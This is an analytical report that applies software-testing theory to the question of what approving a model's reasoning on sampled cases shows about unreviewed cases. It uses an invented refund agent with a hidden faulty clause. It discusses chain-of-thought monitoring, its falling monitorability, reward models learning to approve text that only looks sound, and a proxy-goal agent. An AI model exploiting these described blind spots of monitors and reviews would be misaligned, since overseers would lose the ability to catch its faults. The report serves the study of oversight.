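# What an Overseer's Approval of a Model's Reasoning Shows About Untested Behavior

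## How model reasoning gets approved, and the terms of software testing

A large language model can write out its reasons before it answers (a chain of thought) or afterwards (an explanation). Companies and researchers often read this stated reasoning on a sample of cases, approve it where it looks right, and then let the model work on cases that nobody will read. An overseer is the person who judges the reasoning, or another model that does so on a person's behalf. An approval is the overseer's verdict that the reasoning shown for one case is acceptable. This report is about what approvals on some cases show about the model's behavior on the rest.

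The rest is usually large. A model's decision space consists of all the situations it can meet and the conditions that determine what it does in each. This space grows with every circumstance that might matter, and reviewers think of only some of those circumstances. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes that "unknown unknowns" arise only when a model meets the full range of real-world use. Software engineers have long had a similar problem. When a program passes some tests, someone has to decide how far to trust it on other inputs. Engineers have developed definitions and measures for that decision, but they developed them for programs, and how well each one applies to reading a model's reasons is partly an open question.

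### Where approval happens

The most fine-grained approvals apply to single steps. Process supervision trains a model on judgments of every step in its reasoning, including the last, whereas outcome supervision uses only judgments of the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that gave incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and every step from the mark onward as incorrect. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others or because a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step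 labels on 1,560 solutions. They used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts after each step whether the solution is correct so far.

Human labels are expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper overseers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) names two alternatives, automated judges and sampled continuations. With sampled continuations, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If five of eight attempts reach it, the step scores 0.625. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that this estimate still depends on the final answer, so a wrong step from which the model usually recovers will score well. The survey adds that automatic step labels can still be worse than the judgments of people or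 language models, although filtering for consensus helps.

An automated judge also has to be trained, and its trainers have to keep it from learning to approve everything. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026) reads a theorem and a numbered proof, writes out its assessment, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof, which must be "incorrect" if any step is. When the proof contains an error, the reward for the step labels is the share of truly correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of truly incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A verifier that labels every step correct therefore gets 1 × 0 = 0, and one that labels every step incorrect also gets 0, provided the proof has some correct steps.

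Approval can also serve directly as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematical experts gave proofs 1 point if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if their overall logic was sound but they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. A verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict the experts' score, and its scores then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. An overseer can also approve actions rather than finished arguments. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which the overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later.

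When an overseer's verdicts feed back into training, they change the model being judged. The model learns to produce whatever the overseer approves, which may be good reasoning or text that only looks like it, so later approvals by the same overseer are weaker evidence. This is why exposing a chain of thought to the reward function is a mishap when developers meant to keep it for inspection. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several such incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the most recent one, Anthropic reported accidentally exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

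Overseers also read reasoning without training on it, as a check before a model's development continues or while the model is in use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal to work towards and concedes that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard.

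The usual way to check a model's reasoning while it works is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads what an agent writes during a task and looks for signs that its behavior is unsafe or conflicts with what the user wants. OpenAI uses this monitoring alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in the method but acknowledge that, like every known form of oversight, it misses some misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise presents monitoring alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

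The method may also be getting less effective. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is roughly how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing. The study tracked two proxies for it: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

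Even when a monitor reads every case during use, trust in it rests on the cases where somebody checked its verdicts. The question of what checked cases show about unchecked ones therefore applies to the monitor too.

### Specification, program, test and oracle

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives a four-part framework for testing that is general enough to use here. A specification *s* is what the software should ideally do. Written requirements are an attempt to record *s* and may be mistaken. A program *p* is an attempt to implement *s*. A test *t* is a sequence of inputs that the program accepts. An oracle *o* determines whether the program passes the test, so *o(t, p)* is either true or false.

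Besides the oracle's verdicts, the framework has two statements about whether the program is actually correct. *corr(p, s)* holds when the program is correct with respect to the specification, which usually nobody can know. *corr_t(t, p, s)* holds when the program meets the specification on the single test *t*. If *corr(p, s)* is true, then *corr_t(t, p, s)* is true for every test. Much of the framework's purpose was to separate correctness from the oracle's verdict. Gourlay's older framework allowed each testing system a single oracle and required only that the oracle pass correct programs. Staats and colleagues observe that an oracle that passes everything meets this requirement, so they treated the oracle as a separate component, which testers can choose well or badly.

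In the oversight of a model, the specification is what the people responsible for the model want from it, including whatever they never wrote down. The model takes the place of the program, a reviewed case is a test, and the overseer is the oracle. Approving case *t* means judging that *o(t, p)* is true. Using a record of approvals to draw conclusions about unread cases requires assuming that the approved cases really were right (Staats and colleagues call an oracle "sound" when its passes guarantee this) and that the unread cases resemble them. Either assumption can fail without the other, since even an overseer who never makes a mistake may have read cases that don't resemble the unread ones.

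The software testing framework doesn't fit language models perfectly. In the framework, a program either passes a test or fails it, but a language model usually samples its output and can give different answers to the same question. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem from one model and then needed a procedure to choose among them. A model may fail on a second run of a case that an overseer approved, so a careful record would specify which run was approved.

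Stated reasoning also has no exact counterpart in ordinary testing. Staats and colleagues note that an oracle can use only what it can observe of a program, and that one that inspects internal values may catch a corrupted value before it spreads to the output. A chain of thought is text that the model writes, so it is another output, although it looks like a view of internal values. The overseer therefore needs some further reason to believe that it matches the process behind the decision.

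### Faults, failures and the question of enough

A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is a wrong result that the defect produces on some input. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) draws nearly the same distinction, and also uses "error" for the defect in the output itself. Tests reveal failures, so a fault that no test triggers remains in the system. The survey quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark to this effect, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An engineer who has found a fault in a program can normally point to the lines responsible. In a language model, the fault may be a tendency spread over a great many numerical weights, and an overseer who reads only text can detect it only through its failures, if at all.

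An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough. Zhu and colleagues define it in two forms. As a stopping rule, it is a function *C(p, s, T)* that takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a set of tests *T*, and returns true if testing may stop and false otherwise. As a measurement, it returns a number from 0 to 1, and a higher number means more thorough testing. A familiar measurement is coverage, the share of listed elements, such as the program's statements, that the tests exercise. Any measurement can be turned into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a set of tests is adequate if it exercises at least 80% of the statements.

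Zhu and colleagues also point out that the degree of adequacy measures how thorough the tests were, regardless of whether the program passed. For an overseer, then, "all approved" and "thoroughly reviewed" are different findings. They add that a criterion determines what the tester has to observe. Statement coverage requires a record of which statements ran, while the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted flaws that the tests catch, requires only a comparison of outputs. Similarly, in oversight, a criterion about decisions requires a record of those decisions, and a criterion about reasons requires somebody to read the reasons.

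According to the survey, testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out, and the exact relation between meeting a criterion and being correct remained unclear. Step labeling has also depended on budgets. To make the most of theirs, Uesato and colleagues had people annotate three solutions per problem, and only for problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. This rule for choosing cases is a sensible way to find mistakes to learn from, but it doesn't establish when an overseer can leave the remaining solutions unread.

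### A refund agent

In an invented example, a shop uses an AI agent to decide on refund requests. The agent receives four yes/no facts about each request: whether there is a receipt (R), whether the customer's account is flagged for past abuse (F), whether the amount is over a set limit (A), and whether a staff member referred the request (S). These facts give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible cases, which make up the whole decision space.

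The shop wants a refund exactly when R holds and F does not. That is the specification, and the amount and the referral have no part in it. The agent follows a slightly different rule:

refund if (R and not F) or (A and S).

In the examples the agent learned from, staff may have already vetted the large requests they passed on. The clause "A and S" is a fault whatever its origin. The table lists the agent's decision in every case.

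| | Neither A nor S | A only | S only | Both A and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, no flag | refund | refund | refund | refund |
| Receipt, flag | refuse | refuse | refuse | refund (wrong) |
| No receipt, no flag | refuse | refuse | refuse | refund (wrong) |
| No receipt, flag | refuse | refuse | refuse | refund (wrong) |

The fault causes a failure in 3 of the 16 cases. It causes no failure in the top-right cell, because a refund is due there anyway.

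An overseer reads the four cases in the left-hand column, which are small requests that came without a referral. For each, the agent gives a short explanation that mentions only the receipt and the flag, for instance that the customer has a receipt and a clean account and should get the money back. All four decisions are right, and the overseer approves all four. Even a perfect reader would have found nothing to object to in these explanations, because the clause about amount and referral never applies in that column, and the receipt and the flag alone determine what the agent does.

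Whether four cases were enough depends on the criterion. If adequacy is the share of possible cases read, the review's adequacy is 4/16, or 0.25, which few people would call thorough. But an overseer could reasonably have decided to stop after reading every combination of the facts that the shop's policy mentions. Those facts are receipt and flag, and the four cases include every combination of them, so the review is complete by that criterion.

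Trained systems do end up in this position. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, "get the coin" and "run right" lead to the same behavior, so an observer could watch a thousand levels without finding out which one the agent had learned.

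### What an approval claims

The overseer who approved the four refund cases may have meant that the decision in each case was right, or that the reasoning given for it held up as an argument. The overseer may instead have meant that the agent follows a rule of paying when there is a receipt and no flag, and will keep following it in other cases.

A model can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning, and researchers have measured how often this happens. Uesato and colleagues trained one model using only final answers and another using solutions written by people, and the two gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct answers, however, raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These percentages depend on how disagreements between raters are handled. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters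 must agree that a step is wrong and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a far wider gap on hard logic questions. A model rewarded only for final answers got 91.31% of them right, but a GPT model acting as judge found only 21.97% of its reasoning sound. Rewarding formally checked steps barely changed accuracy, at 92.97%, but raised the share of reasoning judged sound to 76.07%. The judge's verdicts are themselves a model's approvals, and they include any mistakes it makes. Still, an overseer who looked only at answers would have rated the two systems about equally.

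The refund agent shows the other distinction, between reasoning soundly and following a rule. Its four answers are right and its four explanations are sound arguments, so an overseer who claims only that is correct. Only the claim that the agent follows a rule also covers the twelve cases nobody read, and it is false in three of them.

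## When passing some cases tells us about the others

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that passed tests can rule out failures elsewhere if the tests have the right structure, although Dijkstra's remark about bugs suggests they never can. The theorem is sound, but its premises are hard to establish. An overseer who relies on approvals to trust a model in cases they haven't read needs much the same premises, even if nobody has stated them.

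### What makes a test thorough

By a thorough test, Goodenough and Gerhart meant one whose success implies that the program has no errors. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets out their definitions in logical notation. *D* is the set of all inputs, and *OK(d)* means that the program behaves correctly on input *d*. A test *T* is a set of inputs taken from *D*, and it succeeds if *OK(t)* holds for every *t* in it. A criterion *C* marks some of these sets as acceptable tests, so *C(T)* means that *T* meets the criterion. Two properties of a criterion matter:

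- *C* is **reliable** if all tests that meet it agree. For any *T1* and *T2* that meet *C*, *T1* succeeds exactly when *T2* does.
- *C* is **valid** if it leaves room to discover that the program is wrong. Whenever *OK(d)* is false for some *d*, at least one test that meets *C* fails.

To prove the theorem, suppose a criterion has both properties and a test *T* meets it and succeeds. If the program were wrong on some input, some test that meets the criterion would fail, because the criterion is valid. Because the criterion is also reliable, *T* would fail too, but *T* succeeded. So the program is right on every input, including those outside *T*.

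The argument assumes that somebody can tell whether *OK(t)* holds, which for an overseer means never approving a bad case. It also gives no method for finding a criterion with both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the theorem is useful in practice only if testers can show that a test is reliable. They gave examples in which running every statement of a program, or even every path through it, was not enough.

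### Reliability and validity in the refund example

Suppose the overseer of the refund agent reads one case for each combination of receipt and flag, whatever its amount and referral. Each of the four combinations has four cases, so 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different reviews follow this rule. The agent is always right when there is a receipt and no flag, and wrong in one of the four cases for each of the other three combinations. It therefore passes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 of the reviews and fails the other 148. This way of choosing cases is valid, because some of the reviews expose the fault, but it isn't reliable, because the result depends on which cases the overseer draws.

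The overseer's actual review used the same four combinations, but only among small requests without a referral. The criterion is reliable because only one possible review meets it, so the results can't vary. It isn't valid, because the review can never include any of the three cases in which the agent fails. An overseer who repeats this review every month will get the same clean result each time, and may well mistake the repetition for confirmation.

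Zhu and colleagues report a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand that explains the pattern. For any given program, a criterion is always reliable, valid, or both. If it isn't valid, the program has a failure but every acceptable test succeeds. Those tests all give the same result, which makes the criterion reliable. Consistent results can therefore come from a criterion that can't reveal any failure in the program.

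For a faulty program, a criterion is both reliable and valid only if every test that meets it fails. The refund agent has such a criterion, which is to read the four combinations of receipt and flag, always with a large amount and a staff referral. An overseer would be unlikely to choose it without already suspecting the clause about amount and referral. Whether the criterion has both properties also depends on the fault. If the faulty clause were "A and not S" instead of "A and S", the agent would pass this review and still be wrong about large requests that staff had not referred. Once somebody repairs the agent, every criterion becomes reliable and valid, because no test can fail. So the overseer can't establish either property by looking at the criterion alone.

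Howden had shown in 1976, according to Zhu and colleagues, that no computable criterion meets both requirements. This result concerns programs in general and may not apply to small cases. Reading all sixteen refund cases, for instance, is reliable and valid. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, also accepted that the general problem has no solution and worked on a narrower one, testing the control structure of programs that a finite-state machine can represent. A language model with a fixed limit on input length also has finitely many inputs, but too many for an overseer to read. This obstacle is practical rather than a matter of computability, though it is no easier to get around. After these results, testing researchers mostly gave up on ideal criteria and looked for usable approximations.

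### Writing down what the tests assume

One response was to keep the imperfect tests and state what else would have to be true for them to prove the program correct. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, write this as

hypotheses + success of the tests ⟹ correctness.

If a program passes its tests and later turns out to be wrong, at least one hypothesis was false. Testing every possible case requires only minimal hypotheses, while assuming that the program is correct requires no tests. Useful testing lies between these extremes. Bernot and colleagues complain that testers usually leave their hypotheses implicit.

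The refund review shows how much the hypotheses contribute. The overseer has seen four of the sixteen decisions. Each of the other twelve could be a refund or a refusal, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules agree with everything the overseer approved, and only one matches the shop's policy in every case. If the overseer may assume that only the receipt and the flag affect the agent's decision, the other 4,095 are ruled out. In Bougé's general description of testing, the tester knows only that the program belongs to some set of possible programs, and the value of a test depends on what the tester can assume about that set.

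Generalizing from tested inputs to untested ones depends here on a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that if a program is right on any one member of a group of inputs, it is right on all of them. Bernot and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong and can look unreasonable at first, but they point out that testers make it all the time. They also define a regularity hypothesis, under which a program that is right on all inputs up to a certain size is right on larger ones too. An overseer who checks solutions of up to ten steps and then trusts the model with fifty-step solutions is relying on regularity.

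How reliable a uniformity hypothesis is depends on the group of cases it covers. Bernot and colleagues give the example of a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. One rule in its specification says that a number no larger than the first item goes at the front. A tester who picks numbers arbitrarily might insert 2 into a list that begins with 0. The rule doesn't apply there, so the program can pass without following it. In *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, Bernot discusses a related rule where the interesting cases depend on the relative order of four numbers, and recommends one test for each of the 24 possible orders.

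Bernot's system automatically derives such groups from the specification. That wouldn't have helped the refund overseer, because groups derived from the shop's policy wouldn't separate cases by amount or referral.

Weyuker and Ostrand called a group "revealing" if its members either all succeed or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, prefer "homogeneous". Testing one member of a homogeneous group shows whether the rest succeed. In a mixed group, the tested case may succeed while another member fails in use. People can always blame the grouping afterwards, because some finer division would have separated the case that succeeded from the one that failed. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target where it landed. Of the four groups defined by receipt and flag, only the one with a receipt and no flag is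 homogeneous.

Hamlet and Taylor also construct a grouping that is always homogeneous. It puts two inputs together when the specification requires the same output for both and the program gives both the same output. For the refund agent, this produces a group of four cases where a refund is due and the agent pays, nine where no refund is due and the agent refuses, and three where no refund is due and the agent pays. Testing one case from each group would expose the fault, but anyone who knew that the group of three had members would already know the agent was wrong. Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". To show that the program is correct, somebody has to prove that the groups with wrong outputs are empty, and running more cases from the other groups doesn't prove that.

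### An explanation as a uniformity hypothesis

Software testers usually draw their groups of cases from the specification, the code or their own suspicions. A model's explanation of a decision also supplies a group. When the refund agent cites a receipt and a clean account, a reader will naturally extend the explanation to every other request with both, whatever the amount and whoever referred it. An overseer who approves the explanation and relies on it for those other requests has adopted a uniformity hypothesis. This is odd, because the overseer is counting untested cases as tested on the basis of a grouping that came from the system under test.

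Shorter explanations generally apply to more cases. The explanation "There is no receipt, so no refund" applies to eight of the sixteen cases. The policy requires a refusal in all eight, but the agent refuses in only six.

As that example shows, two conditions have to hold within a group: the right decision is the same in every case, and so is the agent's decision. If both hold, one correct case shows that the agent gets the rest right. An overseer can check the first condition by thinking about the policy, without knowing anything about the agent. The second is a fact about the agent, and an explanation can be an excellent argument for a decision without being evidence that the agent decides the other cases the same way. In the refund example, the right decision is constant within all four groups, but the agent's decision is constant within only one.

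Reading explanations can still reveal faults that checking decisions would miss. Suppose a different agent pays everyone who has a receipt and cites the receipt as its reason. When a customer with a clean account requests a refund, the agent decides correctly. An overseer who knows the policy can still object, because the explanation ignores whether the account is flagged, which ought to matter. The original refund agent's explanation would give the overseer no such reason to object.

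Several conditions together would let an approval carry over to unread cases:

| What has to be true | In the review of the refund agent | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's verdict on each reviewed case is right | True | Second opinions, known answers, planted flaws |
| The facts in the explanation settle the right decision | True in all four groups | The policy, and people who know its purpose |
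| The same facts settle the agent's decision | False in three of the four groups | Changed versions of reviewed cases, searches for unstated influences |
| Every case in use belongs to a group with an approved case | True | Coverage measures, records of real requests |
| The agent behaves the same way when a case comes up again | True, because the agent follows a fixed rule | Repeated runs, new checks after an update |

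These conditions bear on Goodenough and Gerhart's two properties, reliability and validity. Suppose the criterion is to read one case from each group. If the facts in the explanations determine both the right decision and the agent's decision, it makes no difference which case the overseer draws, so the criterion is reliable. If the groups include every possible case and the overseer is free to draw any member, the criterion is valid, because any failing case could be drawn. The four small requests met the condition about groups, since every request shares its receipt and flag with one of them. But the overseer always drew small, unreferred requests, so the criterion was not valid.

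The requirement that the agent behave the same way on a repeated case is easy to overlook. Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, observes that even an exhaustive test is conclusive only if the program's operations behave like mathematical functions, with no internal state influencing them, and adds that this is a strong assumption. An agent that remembers earlier conversations violates it. The same refund request may get a different answer on Tuesday because of something a customer wrote on Monday. If the overseer counts the agent's memory as part of the case, however, the two requests are different cases, and the different answers don't violate the assumption.

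An overseer who doubts a uniformity hypothesis can split the groups. Dividing the refund cases by amount as well as by receipt and flag gives eight groups, three of which are still mixed. Dividing them by referral too gives sixteen groups of one case each, so the overseer has to read every case. Gaudel describes the general trade-off, in which weaker hypotheses require larger sets of tests. For a decision that might depend on thirty yes/no facts, the finest division has more than a billion groups.

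Another option is to investigate the doubtful hypothesis directly. *Formal Methods for Software Testing* suggests that explicit hypotheses can guide further proofs, tests or instrumentation of the system. The refund overseer could take an approved refusal, raise the amount above the limit, add a staff referral and run the case again. The agent would pay the refund, which would disprove the hypothesis. An overseer who changed only one of these facts at a time would miss this, because the agent would still refuse.

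### Approving parts and approving wholes

Overseers often approve a model's reasoning one step at a time, or approve one component of a larger system. Weyuker proposed axioms for adequacy criteria, some of which concern when such approvals can be combined. *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997) discusses ten of them, eight for software of any kind and two specific to components.

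One of the general axioms, antiextensionality, holds that two programs can behave identically and still need different tests. Suppose one refund agent applies the two-clause rule, while another looks up the same answers in a memorized list of sixteen. Two cases are enough to test each clause of the rule once, but testing every entry in the list takes sixteen. A criterion based only on the shop's policy would require the same four cases for both agents, so it violates the axiom. To do better, the overseer would need to know how each agent reaches its decisions, but the two agents could give word-for-word identical explanations.

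According to the anticomposition axiom, a set of tests can be adequate for a program *P*, and the outputs *P* produces from those tests can be adequate for a second program *Q*, while the original tests are inadequate for *P* followed by *Q*. For example, an agent might first classify a customer's standing as good or bad, and then classify the request as small or large. An overseer reads and approves one case with a good customer and a small request, and one with a bad customer and a large request. The overseer has now approved both possible results of each step, but has seen only two of the four combinations. With ten such steps, two well-chosen cases could still show every result of every step, but they would cover only two of the 1,024 combinations.

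In process supervision, the overseer has good grounds for approving a solution if every step is right and follows from what came before. But if the model has performed each kind of step well in some earlier solution, that doesn't show it will perform them well in a new order.

Antidecomposition is the opposite problem, where tests that are adequate for a whole system are inadequate for a component inside it. Suppose the shop's website forwards only small, unreferred requests to the refund agent. The agent can then receive only four combinations of facts through the website, so a review of those four cases is complete for the website. If the shop later connects the same agent to its telephone desk, where staff refer large requests, twelve more cases become possible, and nobody has read them.

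Rosenblum accepts both component axioms as true but doubts that they are much use for building a theory. They show only that troublesome programs exist, which is the worst case, and not how often ordinary systems resemble it. They assume that components run one after another, which fits most modular software poorly. They also treat adequacy as all or nothing, although testers rarely satisfy a criterion completely. The first objection applies to language models as well, since the axioms don't show how often a model that handles every step well will mishandle a new combination of steps.

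Rosenblum instead judges the tests of a component by the inputs that the surrounding program will actually send it. A set of tests can then be adequate for the component in general but inadequate for the program, because the tester may have represented some group of inputs by a member that the program never uses. Tests can also be adequate for the program but not for the component in general, if they omit a group of inputs that the program never uses. An overseer's approval is likewise relative to a deployment, so before carrying approvals from one setting to another, somebody has to compare the cases that arise in each.

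### What a proof covers and what it assumes

A proof can show that a program is correct on inputs nobody has tried. If the refund agent's rule and the shop's policy were both available as formulas, someone could compare them and see that they differ whenever A and S hold without a receipt and a clean account. This comparison would need no test cases or uniformity hypothesis.

Proofs also rest on hypotheses. Bernot treats proof as a special kind of testing context, in which the specification's axioms replace the test cases and a theorem prover serves as the oracle. In one of Bernot's examples, the proof assumes that the program offers exactly the operations in the specification and that every input can be built from those operations. Bernot remarks that more than half of all "proved" factorial programs accept negative numbers and then loop on them. The proofs are correct for the inputs they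 cover, but users can enter negative numbers, which they don't cover. For large programs, Bernot advises proving the crucial properties and testing the less critical ones, since complete proofs usually cost too much.

When a language model makes a judgment about a refund or a medical question, the overseer typically has neither the model's rule nor the full specification as a formula. A proof checker can still verify a single mathematical argument that the model produces, and its verdict is about as trustworthy as an oracle's verdict can be. But that verdict doesn't establish whether the model's next argument will be sound, which depends on the model.

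## How much of the decision space the approved cases exercise

Without a proof, testers often rely on a coverage figure to decide how many cases are enough, but the figure depends heavily on what they count. The overseer's four approved refund cases cover 25% of one list of elements and 100% of another, and an overseer would most naturally draw up the second list.

### Coverage criteria for programs

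A programmer might write the refund agent's rule in three lines:

1. If there is a receipt and no flag, refund.
2. Otherwise, if the amount is over the limit and a staff member referred the request, refund.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. The four approved cases reach the first refund and the refusal but never the second refund, so they run two of the three actions. Branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. The first decision does, but the second is always false, so the cases take three of the four branches. Path coverage requires the tests to take every complete route through the program, and the cases take two of the three.

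Path coverage is usually impossible because a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Zhu and colleagues note that statement coverage can be impossible too, since a program may contain dead code that no input reaches, and no general procedure can identify all of it. The refund overseer would have a similar problem if staff never referred requests without a receipt, because some of the sixteen cases would never come up and the overseer might not know which.

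These figures also depend on how the programmer wrote the rule. If it is written as a single decision, "refund if (R and not F) or (A and S)", the four approved cases make it come out both true and false, so branch coverage rises from 75% to 100%. But the agent behaves as before, and its fault is still untested.

Finer criteria apply to the conditions within a decision. Condition coverage requires each condition, such as "there is a receipt", to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Multiple-condition coverage requires every combination of the conditions' values, which means all sixteen cases for the single-decision version. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a compromise that requires, for each condition, two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Such a pair shows that the condition can change the outcome by itself. Aviation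 guidance calls for MC/DC in the most critical flight software.

Five well-chosen cases are enough for MC/DC on the agent's single-decision rule. To show that the amount matters by itself, the tester needs two requests that differ only in amount and get different decisions. Such a pair exists only if staff referred both requests and neither is due a refund. In that case, the agent wrongly pays the larger one, so any review with full MC/DC on the agent's real rule exposes the fault. But the tester can't apply MC/DC without knowing the real rule, and an overseer who knew it could find the faulty clause by reading it.

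### When one criterion subsumes another

One criterion subsumes another if, for every program and specification, any set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because tests that take every branch also reach every statement. Many other pairs of criteria are incomparable, meaning neither subsumes the other.

According to Zhu and colleagues, Frankl and Weyuker proved that a criterion that subsumes another does not necessarily find more faults. In the refund reviews, reading all four small, unreferred requests also covers one request for each combination of receipt and flag, so the criterion that requires those four requests subsumes the looser criterion of one request per combination. That review misses the fault, while 148 of the 256 four-case reviews that meet the looser criterion find it.

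Zhu later proved that subsumption does imply better fault detection if testers choose cases without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. A stricter criterion then also makes them run more tests. Suppose the refund overseer drew requests at random, with all sixteen equally likely, and stopped once all four small, unreferred ones had been drawn. The overseer would miss the fault only if those four all appeared before any of the three failing requests, a 1 in 35 chance. The criterion is the same as before, but the other requests drawn along the way almost always reveal the fault.

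### What there is to count in a model

These definitions are awkward to apply to a language model. The code that runs a model performs much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so a single question can exercise nearly every statement. The decisions that matter are somewhere in the model's numerical weights, and nobody can list them the way they could list a program's branches. An overseer has to count something else, such as inputs, conditions cited in the model's reasoning, reasoning steps, or neurons.

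The invented refund agent has no neurons, but the other counts are easy to work out for its four approved cases:

| What the overseer counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Facts that took both values | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Pairs of values | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Conditions of the stated rule that changed the outcome by themselves (MC/DC) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The same for the agent's real rule | 2 of 4 | 50% |
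| Steps in the explanations given | all | 100% |

Counting inputs does not depend on the model's explanations, but it treats every input as equally informative and becomes useless as the number of facts grows. With thirty yes/no facts, an overseer who read a thousand cases would cover about 0.0001% of the possible inputs. The count also leaves out any circumstance that nobody thought to list.

The list of conditions is short if it includes only those the agent's reasoning cites. The agent's stated rule is to refund when there is a receipt and no flag. In one approved case, the request has a receipt and no flag, and the agent pays the refund. The agent refuses two other requests, one that differs only in lacking the receipt and one that differs only in having a flag. These three cases achieve full MC/DC on the stated rule. The fourth case, with a flag and no receipt, gives the review full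 multiple-condition coverage as well.

Full coverage of the stated rule shows that the agent uses the receipt and the flag, and it would have exposed an agent that mentioned the flag but ignored it. But the amount and the referral never vary in the review, and the fault depends on both. Coverage counts only the conditions that the explanation states, so it can be 100% without testing the condition behind a fault, however many unstated clauses the agent has.

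### Covering combinations of facts

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on the stated rule can list the facts in the input and count their combinations. Lanus and Freeman apply this method, called combinatorial coverage, to AI systems in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. *t*-way coverage is the share of all possible combinations of values of *t* features that appear in the tests. Their example has four animals and three features, which are whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features form three pairs, each with four combinations of values, so there are 12 pairs of values. The four animals include 10 of them, for a coverage of 0.83. The two missing pairs are an animal with hair that doesn't bear live young and an ocean animal that doesn't bear live young.

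The refund agent's four facts form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The approved cases include all four combinations of receipt and flag. They include only two combinations of receipt and amount, because the amount is always small, and two each for receipt and referral, flag and amount, and flag and referral. They include only one combination of amount and referral. That makes 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 13 of the 24 combinations, or 54%. The eleven missing combinations include a large amount with a staff referral, which is the combination that causes the fault.

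A review that covered every pair would have to include a large, referred request. It could still miss the fault, if the only such request had a receipt and no flag, since a refund is due in that case anyway. These five cases cover all 24 pairs, and the agent decides every one correctly:

| Receipt | Flag | Over the limit | Referred by staff | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | refund |
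| yes | no | yes | yes | refund |
| yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | no | refuse |

Covering every pair of values here takes at least five cases, and sixteen different sets of five do it. Thirteen of those sets include at least one failing case, and three include none. Covering every combination of three values would guarantee a failing case, because the review would have to include a large, referred request without a receipt. That takes at least eight cases, half of the decision space. In general, *t*-way coverage is guaranteed to reveal a fault only if some combination of *t* or fewer values is enough to cause a failure. An overseer who hasn't found the fault doesn't know how large *t* needs to be.

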